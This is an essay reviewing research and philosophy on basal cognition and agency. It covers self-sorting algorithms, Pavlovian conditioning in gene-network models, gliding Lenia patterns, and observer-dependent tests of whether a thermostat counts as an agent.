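Ordinary conditions may not reveal which tools work. On a Tufts University page about his research, Levin says that normal development is so reliable that it hides how well living things can solve new problems. His group therefore puts cells and tissues in situations they wouldn't normally meet, and has done the same with simple programs.

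### Numbers that sort themselves

If an experimenter scrambles a tadpole's facial features, the features move to the correct positions as it turns into a frog. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) studies a much simpler version of this task, putting numbers in order. In a program, unlike in a tadpole, every rule is visible, so an undiscovered mechanism can't be responsible for the result.

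In an ordinary sorting program, one controller compares and moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead made each of 100 numbers a "cell" that moves itself, using one of three rules:

- **Bubble sort:** a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
- **Insertion sort:** a cell waits until all the cells to its left are in order, then swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger.
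- **Selection sort:** a cell's first target is the leftmost position. It swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger. Otherwise, its target moves one place to the right.

The self-sorting versions of all three algorithms sorted the numbers. Self-sorting bubble and insertion sort used fewer comparisons and swaps in total than the ordinary versions, while self-sorting selection sort used more.

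The researchers then broke up to three cells. Some broken cells never started a swap, but other cells could still move them. Others could not move at all. The researchers ran each test 100 times and counted the errors that remained, meaning cells smaller than the cell to their left. The self-sorting versions made fewer errors than the ordinary ones with both kinds of damage. These are the averages for two of them with immovable cells:

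| Immovable cells | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

The rules are enough to explain these numbers, so we can predict the cells' robustness without attributing agency to them. In bubble sort, cells swap only with their neighbours, so they can never get past an immovable cell, and the two sides sort separately. The largest number on the left is then usually larger than the immovable cell, which is usually larger than the smallest number on the right, so each immovable cell causes about two errors. In selection sort, cells can swap over any distance, so only the immovable cell ends up out of place, causing about one error.

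### Delayed gratification in a sorting program

The psychologist William James contrasted magnets with Romeo and Juliet. Two magnets on opposite sides of a piece of wood just press against it, while a lover will move away from his beloved to get round a wall. Zhang and colleagues looked for similar detours in the sorting process. They defined sortedness as the share of cells larger than the cell to their left. Whenever it fell and then rose again, they calculated

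delayed gratification = (rise − fall) / fall

In self-sorting bubble sort, the average rose from 0.24 with no broken cells to 0.37 with three. It rose from 1.10 to 1.19 in insertion sort and showed no clear trend in selection sort. Zhang and colleagues concluded that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet obstacles, and so do not backtrack at random.

A small example suggests a different explanation. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 1, 3, and the 4 and the 1 swap places to give 2, 1, 4, 3. This reduces the number of neighbouring pairs in order from two to one. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 3, 4, which has all three pairs in order. Sortedness has fallen by one pair and then risen by two, so delayed gratification is 1.

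But we can also count every pair of numbers in the wrong order, neighbours or not, as in the bookshelf example. That count fell from three to two, then to one and zero, so by this measure the numbers never moved away from the goal. Every swap in bubble or insertion sort lowers the count by exactly one, even when some cells are broken. The apparent sacrifice therefore depends on how the observer measures progress.

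Broken cells change the order of events enough to raise the average, but the cells don't respond to the damage as such. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cells' rules include no check on whether a neighbour is broken or whether a move has helped. The ordinary versions of bubble and insertion sort showed the same trend, so the trend doesn't depend on the cells moving themselves.

### Clusters that nobody programmed

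Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different rules. No cell could detect which rule another was using, yet cells with the same rule tended to cluster during the sorting. They measured clustering as the share of neighbouring cells that followed the same rule, which started at about 0.5. As a control, they gave cells the same rule but two different labels.

| Mixture | Highest clustering | Highest in control |
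|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The researchers suspected that the clusters form because the algorithms differ in speed. Selection sort takes about 1,100 swaps to sort an array, while bubble sort takes about 2,450 and insertion sort about 2,480. Fast cells would therefore separate from slow ones by reaching their places first, and the clusters would break up as the slow cells caught up.

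To test this, they replaced the 100 different numbers with ten copies each of the numbers from 1 to 10. Equal numbers can stand in any order, so sorting them doesn't have to break up the clusters. In both mixtures that included selection sort, the clustering lasted to the end, which fits the explanation. The smaller effect in the mixture of bubble and insertion sort needs another explanation, since these two are about equally fast. It may occur because insertion cells have to wait for the cells to their left, while bubble cells start at once.

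Zhang and colleagues write that the cells act as though they have a strong affinity for each other. This description predicts that the cells should resist separation. In the original experiment they didn't, and clustering returned to 0.5. The difference in speed predicts both the gathering and the separation, so by Levin's own criterion it is the better explanation.

In another experiment, half the rules sorted upwards and half downwards. The arrays settled at 38% to 74% sorted, depending on the mixture, although no rule specified that level. A system can therefore reach a stable state that is not a goal of any of its parts. To show that the state is a goal, an experimenter would at least have to disturb it and check whether the system restores it.

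### Conditioning a gene network

Genes and proteins in a cell form networks in which they raise and lower one another's activity, and biologists describe these networks with equations. In *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021) predicted that some of these networks could undergo Pavlovian conditioning. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) tested 35 published models of gene, protein and metabolic networks in more detail. All the training took place in simulation.

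Pavlov's dogs salivated at food but not at a neutral sound, until repeated pairing with food made the sound effective by itself. In the networks, three molecules took the places of the food, the sound and the saliva. The test for associative memory had five steps:

1. Choose three molecules and run the simulation until it settles.
2. Hold the "food" molecule at 100 times its normal maximum, or at a hundredth of its normal minimum. Continue only if the response roughly doubles or halves.
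3. Do the same with the "sound" molecule, and continue only if it doesn't have this effect.
4. Stimulate both molecules together.
5. Stimulate the "sound" molecule alone. If the response now changes, the network has formed an association.

The researchers tried every ordered choice of three molecules, which makes 720 (10 × 9 × 8) in a network of ten. They also tested for four other kinds of memory. In the simplest, a single stimulus permanently changes the response, as pressing a switch leaves a lamp on.

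Thirty-one of the 35 networks (89%) showed at least one of the five kinds of memory, although the paper's discussion states that all of them have memory. Three of the four exceptions had fewer than four molecules. Thirty networks showed the simplest kind, so 89% is not the share that learned an association.

As a control, Biswas and colleagues created 500 random networks with similar patterns of connections. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks, which the researchers took as a sign that evolution may have favoured memory. But some of the difference may come from the equations, because the biological models were based on the rates of particular chemical reactions, while the random ones used a general formula for gene regulation.

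The random networks did better than the biological ones on one test. When the researchers trained networks on two associations at once, about half of the random networks could retain both, but only two biological networks could. When they trained the associations one after the other, every network lost both.

The conditioning test needs another control. In what Biswas and colleagues call transfer memory, stimulating the "food" molecule alone makes the "sound" molecule effective afterwards. A network with this kind of memory could pass all five steps even if the pairing made no difference, so the tester also needs to check the same three molecules without pairing.

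Even a genuine learned association may not require an agent. *Associative learning in biochemical networks* describes a model of a chemostat, a vessel with a steady flow of nutrients, in which simultaneous exposure to two growth factors leaves a lasting trace, much as in Pavlov's experiments, though few people would say the vessel has goals. Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, report that training made 29 biological networks more integrated, meaning that the whole became more than the sum of its parts. They suggest that learning can strengthen an agent's existence as a unified whole, but a network can become more integrated without having a goal.

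The best case for placing gene networks further along Levin's axis is practical. Many drugs lose their effect with repeated use. Biswas and colleagues looked for a similar decline in gene networks and found it in all 27 models they could test. In 17 of these, stimulating another molecule could stop the decline in at least some cases. If this worked in patients, doctors could restore a drug's effect with a second drug instead of editing genes.

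However, the researchers found these treatments by searching through the complete equations, and training is supposed to make such detailed knowledge unnecessary. Training would save effort only if the same treatment worked in many cells, or if researchers could find it without a full model.

### Learning in living cells

Results from experiments on real cells can also have alternative explanations. In the 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of paramecia, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. Later, the paramecia gathered around a clean wire. Donald Jensen objected that bacteria from the earlier feedings might still be in the water near the wire, so the paramecia could simply have been following food. Gelber disagreed, but testing with a clean wire cannot rule out Jensen's explanation unless the water is also free of bacteria.

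In 2021, the psychologist Ignacio Loy and colleagues reviewed reports of associative learning in invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms. They found weak evidence for it in single cells, with too little replication to establish that it occurs.

The evidence for habituation, a declining response to a harmless stimulus, is stronger. The slime mould *Physarum* is one giant cell with many nuclei. It is slow to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine at first, but this delay gradually disappears. It is still slow to cross when the bridge contains caffeine, so it hasn't just become tired or insensitive to everything. An experiment on associative learning would need similar controls, plus a group of cells that receive both stimuli at unrelated times.

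### Moving patterns in Lenia

Lenia is a continuous cellular automaton, a grid whose cells each hold a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell takes a weighted average of the values around it and updates its own:

new value = old value + Δt × G(weighted average)

G is a fixed function that determines how much the cell grows or decays, and Δt is the size of the step. The program keeps the result between 0 and 1. Some starting arrangements produce a compact pattern that glides across the grid while keeping its shape.

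In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) put four such patterns in ten environments that contained blocked regions. A cell near a blocked region received no information from it and gave more weight to the rest of its surroundings. For example, if half of the usual weight fell inside the region, the other half counted double. The researchers started each pattern in the centre of each environment, facing each of 360 directions, and ran it for 2,000 steps.

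Three of the four patterns tended to avoid the blocked regions. The most successful, called Orbium, curved away more sharply as it got closer. Another often followed the edges of these regions. A third sometimes collapsed into a pulsing shape, then re-formed and left in the opposite direction. The fourth pattern usually disintegrated when it met a blocked region. Cool and colleagues call the avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown.

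They explain it with the geometry of attractors. An attractor is a set of states to which a system returns after a disturbance, and its basin is the set of all states from which the system returns to it. A marble pushed up the side of a circular groove rolls back down, but perhaps to a different point along the circle. Similarly, a Lenia pattern recovers its shape but not necessarily its heading, because the rules are the same in every direction.

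This explains why a pattern can turn, but not why it turns away from danger. To find out, the researchers placed a permanent block, three cells by three, on each pattern's body, testing one point at a time. A block on one side generally made the pattern turn toward the other. Large turns happened only after long recoveries in which the shape became badly distorted. The points where a block caused large turns were next to points where a block destroyed the pattern.

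Orbium's turning points lie in front of its most vulnerable points, so it usually turns before a blocked region can destroy it. The fourth pattern is vulnerable along most of its front and has no turning points ahead of its vulnerable ones. Cool and colleagues don't yet know why some sets of rules produce an arrangement like Orbium's and others don't.

Cool and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation doesn't require the pattern to represent danger. They suggest that its goal may be to preserve its shape. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen defines goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor, but excludes a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, because no flow of energy keeps it active. Lenia has no energy either, so Cool and colleagues would prefer a continuous scale that includes both the ball and the patterns. Returning to an attractor would be very weak evidence of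 agency on such a scale.

"Fear of the unknown" may also be too specific a description. The researchers tested only one kind of disturbance, so a region that distorted the average in some other way might have the same effect. They would need to compare the two to show that missing information causes it.

A Lenia pattern is a mixed case on Levin's axis. An experimenter can steer it with a well-placed block without changing the rules, but once the pattern recovers its shape, the block has no lasting effect except on its position and heading. A reward or punishment would therefore leave almost nothing that could influence its later behaviour.

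### The dispute over basal cognition

The philosopher Fred Adams objects that researchers who ascribe cognition to bacteria and plants use the term too broadly. In his view, cognition requires representations with meaning, such as beliefs, which can be false. A cell can respond usefully to a chemical without such representations.

Levin defines cognition more broadly, as whatever happens between perception and action that lets a system draw on the past or anticipate the future. Both definitions are legitimate, but a claim accepted under Levin's does not support conclusions that need Adams's. For example, if a network has memory only in the sense that a light switch does, its memory gives us no reason to expect it to have preferences.

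Carrie Figdor, another philosopher, is more sympathetic to broad uses of psychological terms, and has argued that a word like "decide" can be literally true of a neuron or a plant. But she also insists on distinguishing an ability from the different forms it takes in different species. Biologists make the same distinction for body parts. A bat's wing and a human arm are forms of the same limb, but a fly's wing is not, even though flies and bats both fly. Similarly, a dog and a gene network may both pass a conditioning test without having the same ability.

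In 2025, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued that biological agency is a concept without a research programme. López-Díaz and Gershenson cite them in *A Matter of Time* (2026) for the complaint that "agency" is often just a label for behaviour nobody understands yet, and that no experiment can refute a claim of agency.

Levin's axis provides a partial answer, because experiments can show that a tool doesn't work. The supposed affinity between sorting cells also led to a prediction that turned out to be wrong. But it is harder to name a result that only the concept of agency could have predicted. The concept's main contribution so far may be to suggest experiments. Zhang and colleagues broke cells in a familiar program because they were treating it like an animal facing obstacles, though the results turned out to have simpler explanations. Levin co-authored the sorting, gene-network and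 Lenia studies, so independent replication would be particularly valuable.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin argued that evolution and the growth of an embryo make a continuum the null hypothesis, so anyone who believes in sharp categories must argue for them. This is a good reason not to assume a boundary at brains or nerve cells. However, gradual changes can have abrupt effects, as when slowly cooling water freezes, and even if there is a continuum, we would still have to find out where a particular network belongs on it.

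Zhang and colleagues also object to Morgan's canon because underestimating agency can lead to missed medical treatments and ethical mistakes. This risk is a reason to test unfamiliar systems, but it doesn't make a positive result more likely.

López-Díaz and Gershenson try to make the concept testable without giving it up. They consider returning to a stable state far too weak a criterion, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do it. They distinguish four conditions instead:

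- **Autonomy:** the system rebuilds the structures that keep it going, using matter and energy from outside.
- **Goal-directedness:** its activity tends to keep it viable.
- **Agency:** it uses expectations that arise within it to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

The proposed signs of agency and open-endedness include behaviour that anticipates events, new ways of using the environment, and skills that improve according to their effect on the system's survival. They do not form a series of successive levels, and a system can show some of them without being an agent.

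By these criteria, the sorting cells are not autonomous, because a programmer supplies their rules and a computer keeps them running. A Lenia pattern maintains its shape, but it doesn't anticipate blocked regions and reacts only once one disturbs it. A conditioned gene network comes closer, because the "sound" can produce a response before the "food" arrives. On its own, the network still doesn't rebuild its parts or act on its surroundings, although the living cell that contains it does.

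The framework is better suited to organisms than to machines. López-Díaz and Gershenson's main argument concerns the biological route, in which agency builds on self-maintenance. A robot that plans far ahead but can't repair itself would show anticipation without autonomy. A universal test that required self-repair would exclude many machines from the start.

To test whether living cells can anticipate a threat, a researcher could repeatedly expose them to a harmless chemical shortly before a toxin. The researcher could then check whether the chemical alone triggers the cells' defences, and whether these cells survive the toxin better than cells that received the two at unrelated times. Cells that use the chemical as a warning should gradually stop responding to it once the toxin no longer follows it.

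## Whether the verdict depends on the observer

People can agree that a thermostat turns on the heating below 20 degrees and still disagree about whether it is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the question has no answer until an observer chooses a frame. A frame is a set of choices about what to test and how, such as the system's boundary, the variables, the timescale and the candidate goals. They conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, even when the system being measured is a person.

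Abel and colleagues start from an account of agency by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to pursue them. They argue that an observer can't check any of these four conditions without first choosing a frame of reference. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof for later work.

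### The four choices

An observer has to say which system is under test. The thermostat could be the box on the wall, the box and the heater, or both of these and the person who sets the dial. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In reinforcement learning, the best policy may change with where a researcher draws the line between a program and its environment. But having to choose a system doesn't make the verdict on that system depend on the observer. A car weighs more with a trailer attached, and this doesn't make weight depend on the observer either. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that their argument also rests on the other three conditions.

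A bird that flaps its wings is the source of its own movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. To make this distinction precise, Abel and colleagues use the causal method of Kenton and colleagues, whose results depend on which variables the model includes. If a model of a heating system includes only the switch and the heater, the action seems to start with the switch. Adding the temperature to the model shows that the switch has a cause of its own. The smaller model is worse, because warming the thermostat by hand reveals that it leaves something out. The case that the verdict depends on the observer is stronger when both models are complete, as when a researcher can label the location of a mouse's cheese either a mechanism or an ordinary variable.

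Goals are the hardest case, because every behaviour fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that values every outcome at zero fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than any other. A reader of *Recognizing Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky, made a similar point about machines. Gears that stay together may look well designed, but a bomb works by flying apart. Abel and colleagues say that any choice of principle for ruling out trivial goals is arbitrary, but that doesn't follow. The rock's supposed goal predicts nothing we didn't already know about rocks, so a principle that admits it is worse than one that doesn't. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames.

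The thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but its rule stays the same. An observer who counts any change in output as adaptation will call it adaptive, and one who requires a change in the rule will not. Abel and colleagues cite their own earlier result that the same is true of every policy. However, the two observers agree about the thermostat and differ only in which property they call "adaptive".

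The argument shows that "the thermostat is an agent" is an incomplete statement, but not that every way of completing it is equally good.

### The comparison with velocity

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on the frame, it is a property of a perspective instead of the system, and so cannot be objective. One reply is that velocity also depends on the frame but is still objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a velocity of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and anyone with the right instruments can check both figures. Similarly, it could be an objective fact that the thermostat is an agent relative to one frame and not relative to another.

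This reply shows that "relative to a frame" doesn't mean "subjective", but physicists know two things about velocity that nobody yet knows about agency: how to convert it from one frame to another, and what stays the same in every frame. At everyday speeds, converting a velocity just means adding the speed of the train, and the difference between two passengers' velocities stays the same. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) aims to formalise observers in general, so that researchers can convert one observer's measurements into another's and identify what does not depend on the observer. For now, even if we know that a thermostat is an agent in one frame, we can't work out whether it is an agent in another.

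Even without such a formula, a researcher can try many reasonable frames and see whether the verdict changes. A person who is told that the heater now cools the room will stop switching it on in winter. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents because people adapt in this way. It makes little difference whether the boundary includes the person's clothes or the pen in their hand. The verdict on a thermostat changes much more easily, and this difference doesn't depend on choosing one special frame.

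### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, looked for a middle position between the view that beliefs and goals are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain and the view that they exist only in the observer's interpretation. His example is a 900-dot picture of five black bars, with some dots in the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a shorter message could describe the bars and list the wrong dots. Dennett counts a pattern as real if a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

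If a random 10% of the dots are wrong, an ideal code needs about 422 bits to identify them, plus a few more to describe the bars. If 25% are wrong, it needs about 730. At 50%, the code saves nothing and the bars have disappeared. A pattern can therefore be real despite many exceptions.

Someone who knows about a real pattern can also predict the next dot better than someone who ignores it. Dennett gives the example of two people who bet on their predictions. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown uses a complicated one that also predicts some of Jones's errors, but each bet takes him more work. Both make money, so both patterns are real, and which one to use depends on how much an error costs and how much time there is to calculate. By contrast, Dennett says, people have got rich by selling the patterns of astrology to others but never by betting on them.

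This criterion gives the observer a smaller role than Abel and colleagues do. If someone converted the dots into another notation, a person might see only noise, but the pattern would still be there. Observers differ in which patterns they notice and use, but they can't make a pattern real by believing in it.

Dennett did accept a deeper kind of uncertainty. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thought this comparison was flawed because two interpretations can lead to different predictions. One might predict that a woman will kill herself and the other that she won't. Yet both could be right about equally often over the years, and there might be no further fact about which one describes her real beliefs. The comparison with velocity has the same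 problem, because observers on the train and on the ground never disagree about whether the train will hit the buffers.

The thermostat's goal passes Dennett's test because someone who knows that the thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees can predict that the heater will come on after a window opens, and so win bets against someone who guesses. But the rule "heat below 20" gives the same predictions, so a goal can be a real pattern without being the better description.

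Successful prediction doesn't settle what counts as a mistake either. Dennett mentions two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Suppose a thermostat set to 20°C always keeps the room at 23°C. We would predict the same temperatures whether we described it as trying to reach 20°C and failing or as trying to reach 23°C and succeeding.

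### Finding the system in the first place

In the examples so far, someone had already picked out the system to be judged, such as the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues likewise assume a clearly identified system when they compare agents with devices. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, works on how to find the system in the first place. He considers simple universes in which many variables change step by step under the same laws everywhere. One example is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The laws treat all cells alike, so they don't mark any group of cells as an individual.

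A glider is a small pattern that travels across this grid. A program can pick out gliders by searching the grid at each step, but then it has to match them from one step to the next. This becomes ambiguous when two gliders collide and a single one emerges. Biehl therefore looks for patterns that extend through time as well as space, and requires every part of such a pattern to make the other parts more probable. For a pattern *x* divided into parts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, he calculates

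log [P(*x*) / (P(*x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ))]

The lowest value over all possible divisions is the pattern's "complete local integration". If it is positive, the pattern counts as an entity.

Suppose the thermostat's circuit is closed half the time, the heater is on half the time, and both are true together 45% of the time. The pair can be divided in only one way, which gives log₂(0.45 / 0.25) ≈ 0.85 bits, so the closed circuit and the working heater form an entity. Suppose a radio is also on half the time, regardless of the heating, so that all three are on together 22.5% of the time. Separating the radio from the other two gives log₂(0.225 / (0.45 × 0.5)) = 0, so the three together don't form an entity, and the calculation gives this result without an observer specifying that the radio isn't part of the heating.

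However, the calculation doesn't single out either the box alone or the box with the heater. If the circuit usually stays closed from one minute to the next, its successive states also make each other more probable, so the box qualifies by itself. The observer also has to supply the variables and their probabilities. For large systems, the calculation is infeasible without approximations, because ten variables can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion.

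An entity need not be an agent, and Biehl notes that soap bubbles also meet the condition for being an entity. He defines perception and action for entities but leaves goals to later work. He starts with entities because an observer must know which actions and perceptions belong together over time before asking whether they serve a goal.

### One thermostat, four methods

Even if observers agree to test only the box on the wall, the Bayesian comparison of agents with devices requires them to choose the candidate rules and goals, their weights, and what the supposed agent believes about the room. Orseau and colleagues did not run their program on a thermostat, but they discuss one informally and place it on a "knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe. If both descriptions make the same predictions, the observed behavior favors neither, and the odds depend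 only on their weights. A goal that is three bits shorter than the rule gives odds of 8 to 1 for an agent, however long the thermostat is observed. Measuring the descriptions with another reference machine might reverse those odds.

The two descriptions can also make different predictions. Radiators stay hot for a while after the circuit opens, so the room overshoots. An agent that wanted 20 degrees and knew this would open the circuit early. Suppose the thermostat's action differs from that agent's in 10 minutes out of 100, while the device rule fits every minute. If the observer averages over all error rates for both descriptions, the odds are

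(1/101) / ∫₀¹ (1 − ε)⁹⁰ ε¹⁰ dε ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

The record then favours a device over an agent by about 17 trillion to one. But if the observer assumes the agent believes radiators cool instantly, its ten apparent mistakes are no longer mistakes, and the odds return to about even.

To use the causal method, an observer must choose the variables and the changes to which the system could adapt. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold, so they conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. By the same reasoning, a thermostat that tried both settings and kept the one that brought the room closer to 20 degrees would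 be an agent by itself.

In the information-processing method, the observer must choose the input and output and decide what counts as memory. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I, which has no memory, and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II. Only Class III systems can be agents, so neither kind of thermostat qualifies.

One possible reason for the split is that Kagan and colleagues describe the bang-bang type as a feedback control system, which suggests a boundary that includes the heater and the room. Another is that some thermostats switch on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so their state at 20 depends on what happened before. The formulas suggest that even a simple on/off thermostat belongs in Class II, because the gain of a Class I system can't depend on its input. Kagan and colleagues also list comparison with a threshold among Class II operations. The thermostat in their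 simulation fits Class I only because an outside signal, rather than the temperature, switches it.

Comparison with blind search gives the least stable result. To calculate Chis-Ciure and Levin's K, which makes this comparison, the observer chooses a goal, the possible moves, the constraints and a measure of the resources used. Suppose the room warms by half a degree per minute with the heating on and cools by half a degree per minute with it off, but never falls below 15 degrees. Starting from 15, the thermostat reaches 20 in 10 minutes. A controller that turned the heating on or off at random each minute would take 110 minutes on average, so K is log₁₀(110 / 10) ≈ 1.0.

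If the goal is instead to stay within half a degree of 20 for an hour, random switching succeeds about once in a billion attempts, and K is 9.0. After 140 minutes, K reaches 21, the flatworm's score, and after a day it reaches 217. If we count the thermostat's wiring as a constraint that the blind controller must also obey, K is 0 in every case.

| Method | Verdict on the thermostat | Basis |
|---|---|---|
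| Bayesian | About even between agent and device | Stated informally by Orseau and colleagues |
| Bayesian, if the supposed agent knows the radiators stay hot | Device, by about 17 trillion to one | Calculated from the method |
| Causal | Not an agent by itself, but an agent together with its creation process | Stated by Kenton and colleagues |
| Information-processing | Class I if on/off, Class II if bang-bang, so not an agent | Classes stated by Kagan and colleagues |
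| Information-processing, using the formulas | Class II even if on/off, so not an agent | Inferred from the definitions |
| Blind search | K from 0 to 217 | Calculated from the method |

Most of these verdicts are compatible. A thermostat can follow a fixed rule, fail to adapt to a new heater, and still keep a room at 20 degrees far better than chance would. The methods seem to conflict only if we treat them all as measuring the same quantity, agency. Dependence on the observer is clearest when one method gives different answers about the same thermostat. The information-processing method depends least on the observer, since its classes are uncertain but its conclusion about agency stays the same. The K measure depends most on the observer, who can raise the score from 1 to 217 without changing the thermostat.

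### What a verdict shows about the observer

Michael Levin has remarked that detecting intelligence is also a test of the observer. For example, Dennett describes a pattern in the Game of Life that could work as a computer and play chess. It might contain around 10 trillion cells, and a screen that showed them all would be about 3 kilometres across. Most people would see only a haze of dots and miss the agent, because they wouldn't know what the pattern was doing. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess and learned to read its moves could predict them by looking for good ones.

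Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, judge claims about computation by how much they help an observer predict and control a system, the same standard Levin uses for agency. Two observers may see different computations in the same system and both be right. In one demonstration, sound waves passing through a granular material carried out several logical operations in the same place at the same time, so each observer could read off a different result. Cells and parasites can also be observers, because they too exploit what happens around them.

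This view differs from Dennett's when an observer has no use for a pattern. Someone with a complete circuit diagram of a chess computer and enough computing power to trace every signal could predict its moves perfectly without mentioning checkmate. If agency depends on what helps a particular observer, the chess computer is not an agent for this one. By Dennett's criterion, the pattern in its moves is still real, because a much shorter description of them exists even if this observer doesn't need it. Dennett's criterion is more suitable for a general test, because whether a system has goals shouldn't depend on how much computing power its observer has.

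Observers may also find it harder to test systems that are very different from themselves. *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* argues that a tester can't rank such systems both accurately and efficiently, and warns that we may become less able to evaluate artificial systems as their senses diverge from ours. More time may not solve the problem. An observer who fails to predict a system's behaviour can't conclude that it has no pattern, because no program can find the shortest description of every record of behaviour.

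As a precaution, testers can first try observers on systems whose workings are known. For example, they could give observers temperature records from several rooms, some with ordinary thermostats and some with controllers that learn how long the radiators stay hot. Observers who see foresight in the ordinary thermostats, or miss it in the learning controllers, should not yet judge an unfamiliar machine.
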